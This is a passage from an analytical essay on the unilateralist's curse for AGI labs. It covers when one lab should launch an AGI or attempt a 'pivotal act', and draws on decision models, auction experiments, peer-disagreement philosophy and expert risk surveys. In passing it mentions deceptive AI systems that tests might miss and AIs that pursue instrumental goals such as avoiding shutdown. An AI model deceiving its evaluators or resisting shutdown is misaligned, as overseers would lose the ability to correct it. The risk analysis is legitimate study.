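In the model, the others hold back only because their independent estimates were too low. AGI builders might hold back for other reasons, each of which changes the correction. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in a note that real actors will have different priors, overlapping information and uncertainty about how many others there are. They say a more complicated model could include all this, but do not build one. The two-actor case is simple enough to extend. The table shows how far an actor should raise its threshold above that of a lone actor.

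| The other actor | Prior mean 0 | Prior mean +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Able to act, independent errors | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Able to act, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Even chance of being unable to act | 0.21 | 0.20 |

If two laboratories rely on the same tests and the same published arguments, then when one overrates its AI, the other probably overrates its own too. The other's reluctance to act is then weaker evidence about the mistakes they share and stronger evidence about whatever differs between them. A laboratory should therefore correct less for the unilateralist's curse, and not at all if their errors are identical.

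A decision that needs a smaller correction is not necessarily safer, because neither laboratory can learn about a shared mistake from the other's restraint. To detect such a mistake, they need a different kind of evidence, such as tests that an outsider has designed on principles different from theirs.

A rival's inability to act changes the correction even more. A rival that would have acted but lacked the means provides no evidence against acting. If the actor thinks its rival was equally likely to be able or unable to act, the correction with a prior mean of 0 drops from 0.54 to 0.21. It drops by more than half because an able rival might well have acted, so the rival's inaction suggests it was probably unable.

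With a prior mean of +1 the drop is large, from 0.90 to 0.20. When everyone expects a pivotal act to be worthwhile, an able rival would very likely have performed one, so the most likely explanation for its inaction is that it couldn't. A high default risk therefore calls for an actor to discount its estimate most when it knows its rivals were able to act, and hardly at all when it has real doubts about that. A project would need good intelligence about what its rivals could do before working out the discount, because a mistake about their abilities could easily matter more than a mistake in the arithmetic.

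The same figures apply to an actor who isn't sure how many others there are. If an actor thinks it is equally likely to be alone or one of a pair, it should raise its threshold by 0.21. This is less than 0.27, the midpoint between 0 for a lone actor and 0.54 for a pair, because the actor's decision matters only if it is decisive, and it is more likely to be decisive if the actor is alone.

A project that wants to act may be tempted to conclude that its rivals are incapable of acting, which would reduce the correction almost to nothing. Even if it is right about their present abilities, a rival that is unable to act only because it chose not to prepare has still held back, and that choice should count as evidence just as a capable rival's restraint does.

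### Where institutions already correct for the curse

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts Bostrom and colleagues' argument and asks where it matters in practice. Many societies already have institutions that stop one enthusiast from deciding for everybody. He finds it hard to imagine a single city starting a geoengineering project over the rest of the world's objections, although plenty of cities could afford one. Long and tedious international negotiations, which developed to solve coordination problems, also make the parties share what they know.

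One of Armstrong's examples is a researcher whose computer search for malaria drugs finds a promising molecule but also flags possible side effects. Many other people are running similar searches, so the curse suggests she should be wary of an unusually good result. Armstrong thinks she should almost certainly pass the molecule on anyway, because later stages of testing exist to catch dangerous ones.

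He makes a similar point about entrepreneurs. The curse gives each of them reason to think the idea is probably worse than it looks, but a market economy benefits from having many people try. In both examples the threshold can stay low because the first step is not the final decision. The researcher is not decisive in the sense the formula requires, and an entrepreneur who was wrong mostly loses his own and his investors' money.

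Armstrong names three conditions under which the curse needs deliberate attention: small probabilities of extreme harm, weak regulation, and new technology. Extreme disasters are so rare that institutions have had no practice in preventing them. There is also little data about them, so people rely on theoretical models, and their estimates diverge more widely. He gives the example of research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, which scientists defended by citing safety reviews meant for ordinary laboratory risks. He thought future AI would meet all three conditions, though the AI of 2016 did not.

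He also distinguishes companies by size. A large technology company can release a product to an enormous number of people at once. If the product becomes popular, governments may be unable to withdraw it even if it does harm. He concludes that such a company should allow for the curse before release, while a small one can rely more on regulators to step in later. By that standard, AGI builders should allow for the curse more than almost anyone else.

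A launch would resemble the malaria molecule if it happened in stages and somebody outside the company could stop it at each one. The builder could then accept a lower confidence threshold for the early stages, because others could catch a mistaken estimate before it did much damage. This works only while the AI can still be stopped. A pivotal act is harder to divide into stages, because the early ones would warn the targets and give them time to defend themselves. Whoever performs it would therefore usually have to be confident about the whole act at the start.

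### A launch and a pivotal act under the same rule

Suppose five builders could each launch an AGI, and all began with high hopes for what it would do for medicine and prosperity, corresponding to a prior mean of +1. A builder alone in the field should launch on any estimate above −1. With four capable rivals, it should launch only if its estimate exceeds 0.73, which makes it 89 percent confident, on its own assessment, that the launch would be beneficial. High hopes make the correction larger, because four other builders with the same hopes have each weighed their own evidence and decided not to launch.

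The same numbers apply to five projects that could each perform a pivotal act and that all believe the default is terrible, because the formula does not depend on whether an actor is hopeful or frightened. Anyone who uses the curse to argue that a builder should treat the inaction of four rivals as a warning must say the same about a project considering a pivotal act.

The correction may be small in both cases if only one project is ready. The first builder to reach AGI learns almost nothing from its rivals' inaction, because they can't launch yet. But the formula assumes that everyone decides at once, and a real builder can wait. After a year, some rivals might be able to launch, and whether they did would be informative. A builder that launches as soon as it can gives up that evidence. Whether waiting is too risky depends on what the rivals would do in that year, and so again on the default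 risk.

The two cases differ in what a rival's restraint implies. If four capable builders decline to launch an AGI, that is a reason for the fifth to think that launching is a bad idea. For a project considering a pivotal act, the same restraint also weakens the case for acting. The act is meant to prevent reckless launches, and builders who could launch but don't are evidence that the default risk is lower than the project feared. If those builders could also have performed a pivotal act and chose not to, that is further evidence against the act. The project could reply that the least cautious builder has not arrived yet. That may be true, but the case for acting would then depend on a forecast about builders who do not yet exist, which is likely to have a larger error than an estimate of anything the project can test.

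A commenter under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* thought that a laboratory's own attitude would hardly matter once it had an aligned AGI, because the AGI would talk it out of a harmful pivotal act or into a beneficial one. An aligned AGI might indeed estimate the act's value with much smaller errors, which would call for less shading. But the laboratory would take the advice only because it believed its AGI was aligned, and the curse inflates that estimate too.

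## What experiments and history show about acting on one's own judgement

In theory, the more people who could each take a step alone, the stronger the evidence each should demand before taking it, but people seem to make only a small part of this correction. Lewis, Allen and colleagues tested this directly in eight experiments with 1,518 participants (*It Only Takes One*, 2024). Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges considered imagined scenarios, and laypeople played economic games. Everyone who could bring about the event had the same goal and differed only in what they knew, as in the model of the curse.

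People often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than holding back, even though others might know more. They also disliked being the only person responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes passed up actions that looked worthwhile, but on balance they still acted too often. Lewis and colleagues found that the fear of sole responsibility reduced this tendency to act too often when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

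### A game with two boxes

In *Unilateralist*, Baldava rebuilt one of the games as a computer simulation. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group must open B if at least one player chooses it, and otherwise opens A. Each player privately receives a clue that points to one box and is right with a stated probability, anywhere from 51 to 100 percent. Players decide in advance how reliable a clue pointing to B must be before they will act on it.

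A player's choice matters only if everyone else leaves the group with box A, so this is the problem of the juror under a unanimity rule. If all n players use the same threshold t, a player whose clue is exactly that reliable should be indifferent between the boxes. That happens when

t/(1 − t) = ((2 − t)/t)^(n−1)

The left side is the odds in favour of B from the player's own clue, and the right side is the odds against B from the restraint of the other n − 1 players. The solution rises from about 74 percent with three players to 96 percent with forty, because only a nearly certain clue can outweigh the restraint of thirty-nine other people.

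Real players hardly changed their thresholds with the size of the group. In Baldava's approximation of the experimental data, the average threshold was 76 percent with three players and 77 percent with forty. Raising the prize from a cent to a dollar added about four points whatever the size of the group. Each cell in the table gives the average threshold and, in brackets, the chance that the group opens B when the prize is in A. These chances follow from the simulation's assumption that individual thresholds have a standard deviation of 13.5 points.

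| | 3 players | 5 players | 40 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| People playing for a cent | 76 (21%) | 76 (32%) | 77 (95%) |
| People playing for a dollar | 80 (16%) | 80 (25%) | 81 (89%) |
| Equilibrium | 74 (19%) | 82 (16%) | 96 (6%) |

Three people playing for a cent do about as well as theory allows, but this looks like luck, because they use roughly the threshold they would use in a group of any size, and it happens to suit a group of three. A group of forty with that threshold opens box B almost regardless of where the prize is.

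The size of the prize should make no difference, because a bigger prize increases the loss from both kinds of mistake equally. People were still more careful when the prize was bigger, which fits the fear of sole responsibility. Groups of three were slightly more careful than in equilibrium. They opened B by mistake less often, but when the prize was in B they missed it 28 percent of the time instead of 17.

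AGI looks like the favourable case that Lewis and colleagues identified, with few actors and very high stakes. But with five players, the dollar prize closes less than half of the gap between what people do and what they should do. Outside the laboratory, the fear of blame may also restrain pivotal acts more than launches. A builder that expects a rival to launch next month will not feel solely responsible for a catastrophe that it thinks was coming anyway, while somebody who destroys the world's graphics processors would almost certainly feel responsible. However, anyone convinced that everybody is about to die might feel more responsible for doing nothing, and a game played for a dollar is poor evidence about people who believe that.

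### How bidders learn

Oil companies did learn to lower their bids, slowly and at some expense. In *bidding science saved*, an article in the petroleum geologists' magazine AAPG Explorer, Ed Capen recalls that his employer, Atlantic Refining, won almost everything it bid on at a Gulf of Mexico sale in the early 1960s, which strained its budget for a couple of years. Before the next sale, the geologists lowered their estimates of the chance of finding oil, the geophysicists assumed smaller deposits, and Bill Campbell in the research department took off another 30 percent or so. Each made these cuts without allowing for the others', and the company bought nothing.

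Campbell and Robert Clapp then simulated the bidding 20,000 times to find out how large the correction should be. The company ended up bidding about 30 percent of what it thought a tract was worth, depending on the competition and the uncertainty, and Capen remembers one sale where this saved about $300 million.

The failed attempt is a warning for a careful AGI builder, which could end up refusing launches it ought to make if its safety team, board and chief executive each add a private margin for the curse. Capen also recalls that many managers disliked the new method because they would rather win leases than maximise profit. The results of a sale often took five to ten years to become clear, by which time the people responsible had moved to other jobs.

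Field data from oil leases are hard to interpret, so economists turned to the laboratory. EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, reports that inexperienced bidders on average earn nothing or lose money, and that many go bankrupt. In Kagel and Levin's *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions* (1986), bidders who had already taken part in at least one experiment made money in small groups but lost it in larger ones. Kagel and Levin concluded that experienced bidders had become sensitive to the strategic side of the auction but not to what it implied about the item's value.

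This result gives little hope that practice will teach people to reason about the case in which they are decisive. Bidders can learn that a certain level of aggression loses money without learning why, so they have nothing to go on when conditions change. Kagel and Levin report in their research overview, *Winner's Curse*, that people who had learned to avoid losses against three rivals fell into the curse again when they faced six.

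Professional experience did not protect bidders either. *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions* (Dyer, Kagel and Levin, 1989) compared students with construction executives. Participants offered to do a job whose cost they could only estimate, so they risked winning because they had underestimated it. The executives suffered from this winner's curse much as the students did, and having more bidders made it worse for both groups. The executives presumably had ways of avoiding such losses in their own businesses, but these did not carry over to the experiment.

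AI companies have plenty of practice at releasing products, most of which they could withdraw or patch. If what people learn against three rivals doesn't help them against six, what a company learns from releasing chatbots may not help it decide whether to launch an AGI. It could even learn the wrong lesson. A company that has overruled its worried employees ten times without disaster has learned that worried employees are usually wrong. But even if each such decision had a one in twenty chance of causing a catastrophe, the company would have about a 60 percent chance of making ten of them without one.

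People also get more feedback from acting than from holding back. A bidder who pays too much eventually finds out how much oil there was, but a builder that decides not to launch never learns whether it was too cautious. Someone planning a pivotal act gets no feedback until the one occasion on which it matters. Economists were at first sceptical of the winner's curse because bidders who kept overpaying should learn or go out of business. That argument assumes a long series of auctions, and nobody could learn from launching an AGI that killed everyone.

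Two findings are more encouraging. First, bidders do better in open auctions, where those with higher estimates can watch others drop out, although the improvement disappears when they go back to sealed bids. A builder that sees four rivals publicly decline to launch is in something like an open auction, whereas a project secretly preparing a pivotal act while others do the same is in something like a sealed-bid auction. Second, public information about an item's value raises the seller's revenue when bidders are experienced but lowers it when they still suffer from the curse, apparently because it pulls down the most inflated estimates. Published safety tests might restrain an overoptimistic builder in the same way, even if it had never thought about the curse. But just knowing that somebody else is better informed doesn't seem to be enough, since bidders did no better when they knew that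 one participant had been told the item's true value.

### The historical record

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history as a whole does not clearly support their principle of conformity. If people correct for the curse so poorly, well-meaning people acting alone should often have caused harm, and some did, as with Austin's rabbits. But much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues admit that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped investigating whether the Earth goes round the Sun, which they call embarrassing for their argument.

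The published version leaves Galileo out but keeps Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to them presumably thought a leak would do no good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people and respected the result, the documents would have stayed secret.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, builds on this concession. It adds other people who did good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. It then argues that many forces already discourage independent action: people conform by reflex and stay loyal to their friends, societies punish dissenters with anything from prison to a lack of funding, and better ways of doing things are hard to find. On this view,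 a general rule of deference would slow progress further. In areas that do call for caution, such as weapons technology, the post argues that people already understand the dangers and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. It concludes that anyone who wants to stop a project should argue about the specific harm it would do.

The last point is a good one, but it assumes people agree on where the dangers lie, and they do not agree about AGI. Mistaken altruists are also not always a minor factor in the risk from weapons. Lewis and colleagues give the example of the scientists who synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its genome. Other researchers might have refrained for fear of helping someone make a weapon.

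### What a good record would prove

A list of successes is weaker evidence against the curse than it looks, because the model predicts many of them.

Suppose that half of all initiatives have a true value of +1 and half of −1, and that five people could undertake each one. If they all act on any estimate above zero, practically every good initiative happens, along with 58 percent of the bad ones. About 63 percent of the initiatives carried out would then be good, or 78 percent of those on record if historians forgot half the failures. Acting alone would leave the world better off by an average of 0.21 per initiative considered. If everyone used the corrected threshold of 1.13 instead, the average gain would be 0.43. People would therefore lose about half the possible gain to the curse, and counting successes would not reveal the loss.

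Historians may well forget failures. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that solo successes might be more memorable because they were more extreme, even if they were rarer. When the danger is extinction, the record also looks safer than it should because only survivors can study it. If humanity had run a 1 percent risk of extinction a hundred times, it would have had a 37 percent chance of surviving them all. The survivors would find no extinctions in the record, just as they would if there had never been any risk. They could still see near misses and smaller disasters, so the record has some value, but it cannot include the outcome that people fear most from AGI.

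Several of the cases also don't fit the model, because the people involved did not share a goal. Tubman's opponents wanted to keep slaves. A commenter under the post made the same objection about Galileo, because the Church had different values, and about the Pentagon Papers, because many of those who kept them secret had taken part in what they revealed. The post also lists Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Petrov kept a mistaken alarm from going any further, which makes him a spoiler and a poor precedent for starting something on one's own judgement.

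### Whether past mistakes were smaller

Other commenters accepted that acting alone had mostly turned out well but doubted that this would continue. One argued that if the inventor of the machine gun had held back, somebody else would have invented it slightly later, whereas some inventions now could end human history or make it permanently safer. Another replied that people in every age could have said this about their own time, and a third listed bronze, gunpowder and new trade routes as changes that people had feared but that had not had really terrible results for humanity in general.

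The commenters who think this age is different have the better argument about AGI. Any generation that survived its inventions could have said that earlier fears were exaggerated, even if it had only been lucky. Most earlier mistakes also left people able to recover. If Ignaz Semmelweis had been wrong that doctors should wash their hands before delivering babies, the doctors who listened to him would have lost a little time. One commenter suggested the printing press as an old technology that gave individuals enormous power, and another answered that a text has no effect until many people agree to read it and pass it on. A launch or a pivotal act, as their critics imagine them, would take effect without that kind of agreement.

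### Luck or a counterweight

Bostrom and colleagues offer two explanations of how acting alone could have served humanity well even though the curse is real. One is luck. Thousands of separate bad bets would be unlikely to succeed overall, but these bets may all have depended on whether science and innovation would turn out to be beneficial. In that case people were in effect making one large bet, which could easily have succeeded even if it was a bad one, so the good record is no reason to keep acting alone.

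Their other explanation is that people used to defer far too much to authority, and the curse pushed them back towards a sensible level of independence. This is close to the post's own view. Unlike the first explanation, it implies that removing the curse while people remained too deferential could make things worse. Bostrom and colleagues think the bias towards conformity has probably weakened in science, where careers now depend on being original and first.

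The argument that the curse usefully offsets excess caution looks even weaker for AGI builders. Investors and customers reward the company that launches first, so builders have little excess caution to offset. Laws, loyalties and the fear of retaliation, however, strongly discourage a pivotal act. If the curse is useful wherever people are too reluctant to act alone, that is a better argument for someone performing a pivotal act than for a reckless builder.

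That argument assumes the reluctance is excessive, but rules against destroying other people's property prevent many harmful acts. The argument also has to apply to the people who would make the decision, but the recruitment Critch described would already have filtered out most of those who felt the reluctance.

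## Disagreement among peers and when to defer

In the cases discussed so far, each actor has had to guess the others' opinions from their inaction. But AGI builders and their critics regularly publish their opinions, so anyone about to launch an AGI or perform a pivotal act will know of well-informed people who think it's a terrible idea.

Suppose a project puts the chance that its pivotal act ends in disaster at 10 percent. Four others, who seem to have equally good information and judgment, put it at 50 percent. If the project gives all five opinions equal weight, its estimate rises to (10 + 4 × 50)/5, or 42 percent.

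Whether the project should still act depends on the default risk, and people who doubt the act will often also doubt that this risk is high. Suppose the project puts the default risk at 90 percent and the other four each put it at 20 percent, for an average of 34 percent. Acting would cut the risk of catastrophe from 90 percent to 10 percent by the project's own figures, but raise it from 34 percent to 42 percent by the averaged figures.

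### Giving everyone equal weight

Two people are epistemic peers on a question if they are about equally well informed and equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's standard example, from *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), two usually reliable friends work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become about as confident in the other's figure as in her own until they have checked. The first friend can't dismiss the second by reasoning that the answer is $43 and so the second must have made a mistake, because that assumes the figure in dispute. Christensen would allow her to dismiss an answer of $450, because that is more than the whole bill.

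Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) states this equal-weight view precisely. When you and an adviser disagree, your confidence that you are right should match how likely you thought you were to be right in such a disagreement, as judged before you thought the question through. Otherwise you could decide a hundred disagreements in your own favor and conclude that you are the better judge without ever having checked an answer.

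The project in the example does badly on Elga's test. Before it assessed its own AI, it would hardly have predicted that if one project in five came to favour a pivotal act, that project would be the one to trust. Anyone who knew about the curse would have expected that project's judgement to be the one to distrust.

Elga's view does not require two friends who disagree about abortion to adopt a middle position, because they usually disagree about many connected questions too, so neither counts the other as a peer on the subject. Similarly, people who think alignment is very hard tend to disagree with AGI builders about how fast AI will improve and whether tests can catch a deceptive system. A project could use this exception to disqualify everyone who disagrees with it from being a peer, but it would then lose its outside check and still need a reason to think its own judgement reliable.

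### The evidence behind the numbers

Thomas Kelly objects that averaging discards evidence. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), he imagines two people with the same evidence, which supports a probability of 20 percent. One says 20 and the other says 80. Equal weighting moves both to 50, although one of them had made no mistake. Kelly thinks the original evidence still counts alongside the two opinions, so the person who read it correctly should stay closer to 20. He grants that if enough independent peers agree, their agreement can overwhelm a person's own reading of the evidence.

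Kelly is probably right about what the evidence supports, but it is hard to see how a project could use his view. Someone who has misread the evidence feels as sure of their reading as someone who has read it correctly. And because of the unilateralist's curse, projects about to act alone are more likely than others to have misread the evidence in favour of acting.

Averaging also leaves out the reasons for people's estimates. Suppose all five started from the same probability of disaster and then each found independent evidence. The combined probability under Bayes' rule depends heavily on that starting probability, but the average of their estimates is 42 percent regardless.

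| Shared starting point | The project's 10% reflects | Each peer's 50% reflects | All evidence combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no evidence | strong evidence of danger | 99.9% |
| 30% | evidence of safety | evidence of danger | 77% |
| 50% | strong evidence of safety | no evidence | 10% |

In the bottom row, the four peers say 50 percent because they have no evidence either way. Only the project has learned anything, so it should keep its estimate. In the top row, the peers also say 50 percent, but each has found evidence that multiplied the odds of disaster by nine. The project should therefore find out why the others say 50 percent before it averages their estimates with its own.

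### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two rational people have the same prior, and their probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two probabilities, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

In the proof, each person's information sorts the possible situations into groups that she cannot tell apart. The smallest set of situations that is common knowledge between the two consists of whole groups of the first person's. She would give the same figure, say 10 percent, in every one of those groups, because otherwise her figure would not be common knowledge. The event's probability over the entire set is therefore 10 percent. The same reasoning applies to the second person, so her figure must also be 10 percent.

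If Aumann's agreement theorem applied to real actors who knew one another's estimates, the curse would disappear, since they would all estimate the same value. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that it applies. They find the assumption of identical priors especially problematic, and think that making everyone's honest estimate common knowledge may be as hard as sharing the data. Honesty is even harder in the case of AGI, since a builder has commercial reasons to sound confident about safety, and a project planning a pivotal act has to hide its opinion from the rivals it would need to consult.

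In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), Robin Hanson tried to weaken the assumption that people share the same priors. Roughly, he argued that someone who knowingly keeps a different prior must think it came from a more reliable source than other people's did. A founder who attributes his hopes for AGI to an optimistic temperament would need some reason to think that optimistic people are better at predicting how AGI will turn out.

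Peers can agree completely and still leave evidence unused. Suppose two laboratories run different tests on the same AI, each equally likely to read high or low, and the AI is dangerous exactly when the readings differ. Each laboratory knows only its own reading, so each estimates a 50 percent chance that the AI is dangerous. Sharing these estimates would not change them, but the laboratories would know the answer if they compared readings.

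### Complying in action

Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", that an actor who still disagrees after all this may keep its belief but should not act on it alone.

This can be the right rule even for a group that contains a much better judge than the rest. Suppose one of five projects gets such questions wrong 1 percent of the time, while the other four each get them wrong 30 percent of the time, independently. If an act was equally likely beforehand to be good or bad, and only the more reliable project favours it, that project should still be 77 percent confident that the act is good after counting the four verdicts against it, so it would be right to keep its belief.

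Now suppose that every project believes it is the good judge and acts on its own verdict. A harmful act would go ahead 76 percent of the time. If all five followed the majority's verdict, it would go ahead 9 percent of the time, although they would also block 9 percent of good acts. Letting the good judge decide alone would work better than either, with a 1 percent error rate for harmful and good acts alike, but the five would have to agree on which project that was.

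The good judge may object that holding back won't stop the other four, and that it would be giving up what it thinks is a good bet. This would be hard to answer if it could be sure that it was the good judge. But the other four are just as sure, so a rule that exempted projects that are sure of themselves would restrain nobody. Bostrom and colleagues say that some moral theories would treat deference as a duty and others only as a useful guideline. They compare deference with Joseph Raz's defence of legal authority, which holds that a person should accept an authority if following it would lead her to do what she has reason to do more reliably than following her own judgement would.

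Defying in thought also helps the group, because people who defer too early distort the opinions that others defer to. Suppose the five speak in turn, and each reports the midpoint between her own view and the average of the reports so far. The first says 10 percent. The others privately think 50 but report 30, 35, 37.5 and 39. The reports average 30 percent, while the private views average 42, because the first speaker's opinion counts for almost half of the result instead of a fifth.

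At an AGI company, the first speaker is often the chief executive. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article on how Dario Amodei leads Anthropic's workforce through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, which have given the company a shared "constellation of beliefs". Even if those beliefs are correct, their common source is another reason, besides the recruitment Critch described, not to count every employee as a separate peer.

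### Modesty and its critics

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that people should usually defer in belief too, preferring the consensus of experts, or an idealised version of it, to their own convictions, because individual judgement tends to be biased and overconfident. One of his examples is day trading, where anyone who buys a share because it looks cheap is betting against people willing to sell it, many of them better informed.

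To address the problem of the first speaker, Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* separates a person's "credence by my lights" from her credence all things considered. She might put a claim at 80 percent on her own reading of the evidence and 60 percent after allowing for her peers' views. Lewis recommends that she usually report the 80 percent publicly, so that others can combine it with their own views without double counting, and keep the 60 percent for herself. An actor deciding whether to launch an AGI should presumably use her all-things-considered credence.

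Some philosophers think this kind of modesty is incoherent, since a person who doubts her own standards of reasoning has to use those standards to doubt them. Daoust replies in *Should Agents Be Immodest?* that modesty is at least permissible for people of limited ability who work together, as jurors do.

Yudkowsky attacks modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), arguing that an expert consensus deserves trust only where somebody stands to gain by correcting its mistakes. In his view, the Bank of Japan kept money too tight for years and its officials had little to gain by changing course, so he felt entitled to side with the economists who criticised them. His other main example is his wife's winter depression. The usual light boxes had failed, and he found no study that had tried much more light, so he filled their home with bulbs, which helped. A modest person would have assumed that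 somebody had already tested such an obvious idea. Yudkowsky suspects that people often defer because they fear looking arrogant, not because deferring makes them more accurate.

These are good reasons to think for oneself, but neither example involves an irreversible step that others opposed. Yudkowsky risked only the price of some light bulbs and could see within weeks whether they worked, and he only held an opinion about the Bank of Japan. Someone could agree with the whole book and still comply in action. The argument also gives less support than it seems to for a builder about to perform a pivotal act, because if commercial incentives make builders' opinions on safety untrustworthy, that builder's opinion is untrustworthy too.

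### Who the peers are

The people best placed to check a builder's judgement seem to be those at other builders, but they chose to work there. Suppose that well-informed people's estimates of how well a builder can control AGI are normally distributed around the truth, and that only the more confident half go to work for builders. The average estimate among those who do will be too high by about 0.8 standard deviations, and consulting more of them will not reduce this error.

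Surveys show that builders' staff and everyone else disagree widely, but mostly about capability. For *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues surveyed 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 US adults in August 2026. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75 percent of their own work by 2030, while employed adults expected 28 percent. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed over how fast it would improve.

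The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected AGI by 2050, assuming it comes this century. The survey defined AGI as AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's risk forecasts from a survey in May and June 2026. The table combines the surveys, with a dash where they give no figure for a group.

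| | Anthropic staff | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Capability* | | | | |
| Expect AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | – | – | 39% |
| Median year for AGI, if it comes this century | – | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| *Overall effect* | | | | |
| Expect AI to be good for the US over 20 years | – | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| *Risk* | | | | |
| Chance by 2050 that AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | – | 62% | 70% | 35% |
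| Chance by 2100 that AI kills over a tenth of humanity, if progress is slow | – | 2% | – | – |
| The same, if progress is rapid | – | 10% | – | – |

The public is more pessimistic about AI than experts are, but thinks a serious accident is less likely. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told Wiblin in 2025 that the public fears AI is fundamentally uncontrollable. So it would be a mistake to infer a group's estimate of the danger from its general mood or its views on capability.

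Anthropic's staff expect far more from AI than the public does, and it is easy to make the same mistake of taking this for complacency. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), leading AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent or sometimes far higher. A worried person can still join a builder if she thinks that builder makes the outcome safer. Companies may therefore select for confidence in the company, and a lone actor is likely to have too much confidence in itself.

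Outside experts don't have this problem, but they know less about the system. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with dangerous scientific secrets, where informing outsiders would release the secret. They suggest imagining what outsiders would recommend if they knew it. A project could try this, but the imagined advice would still depend on the project's own judgment.

Many AI experts have also thought little about this risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at practically zero. In its survey of 111 experts, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue similar means, such as avoiding shutdown. The least worried experts knew the fewest such ideas. That may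 be because the arguments are convincing, or because people who already worry are the ones who read them.

Survey answers also depend heavily on how the question is asked. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), asked 2,778 AI researchers for probabilities, and the median researcher gave outcomes as bad as human extinction a 5 percent chance. When another survey asked an open-ended question about what worried researchers most about AI, only about 3 percent of 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk, as Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports. The share was the same in industry and academia, which is weak evidence against the idea that companies attract unworried researchers. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance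 of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, but a loss of $100 billion could count as catastrophic. An actor that wanted to look modest could choose whichever of these figures suited it.

Critics of AGI are a questionable panel of peers for a different reason. Many of them learned about the danger from the same few writers, so they may all be wrong together. If the errors of a hundred critics have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only about as accurate as that of two independent judges. If the four peers' errors in the opening example were correlated to that degree with one another but not with the project's, the four would together count as 1.6 people, and the result would be 35 percent instead of 42.

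An actor that consulted only other builders would make a powerful group more powerful. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this worry with mafia bosses whose cartel works better if each defers to the rest. They leave open whether everyone an initiative affects should have a say. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in which 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. That figure is relevant to who may decide to risk a launch, though it is little evidence about whether the launch would be safe.

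### Claims to an exemption

If a builder puts the risk of its own launch at 10 percent and four peers put it at 50, the average is 42 percent, the same as for the project with the pivotal act. To keep its own figure, either one needs a reason that its rivals could not equally give.

One candidate is the belief behind Tan's saviour premium, that a builder is more careful than its rivals. Fortune (2026) reported the resignation of a researcher who wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no other company would be as careful. That belief may be true of Anthropic, but if five companies hold it about themselves, under Elga's test each has a 20 percent chance of being right until it has evidence independent of its own opinion of itself.

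Another reason is that the critics are unreasonable. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warns against thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way" and complains that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024. He also says that many people have thought soberly about the risks for years, and he may be right about the loudest critics. But a review in The Philosopher describes Nathan Ballantyne's argument that our judgement that opponents are biased may itself come from a bias that makes us overlook our own biases. Performers are open to the same charge when they attribute everyone else's calm to money or wishful thinking.

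A good record of prediction would be a better reason to defer, because others can check it. People who expected fast progress have a good record on capability. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May the research organisation METR put an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year left. An outsider who doubted the builders' timelines should probably defer to them more.

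Nobody has a comparable record of predicting extinction. The experts also put the risk of catastrophe five times higher if progress is rapid, so a builder whose staff are right about speed has no reason to feel safer. A builder that accepts its own staff's view of capability and the outside experts' view of the consequences would put the chance that AI kills more than 800 million people this century at 10 percent.

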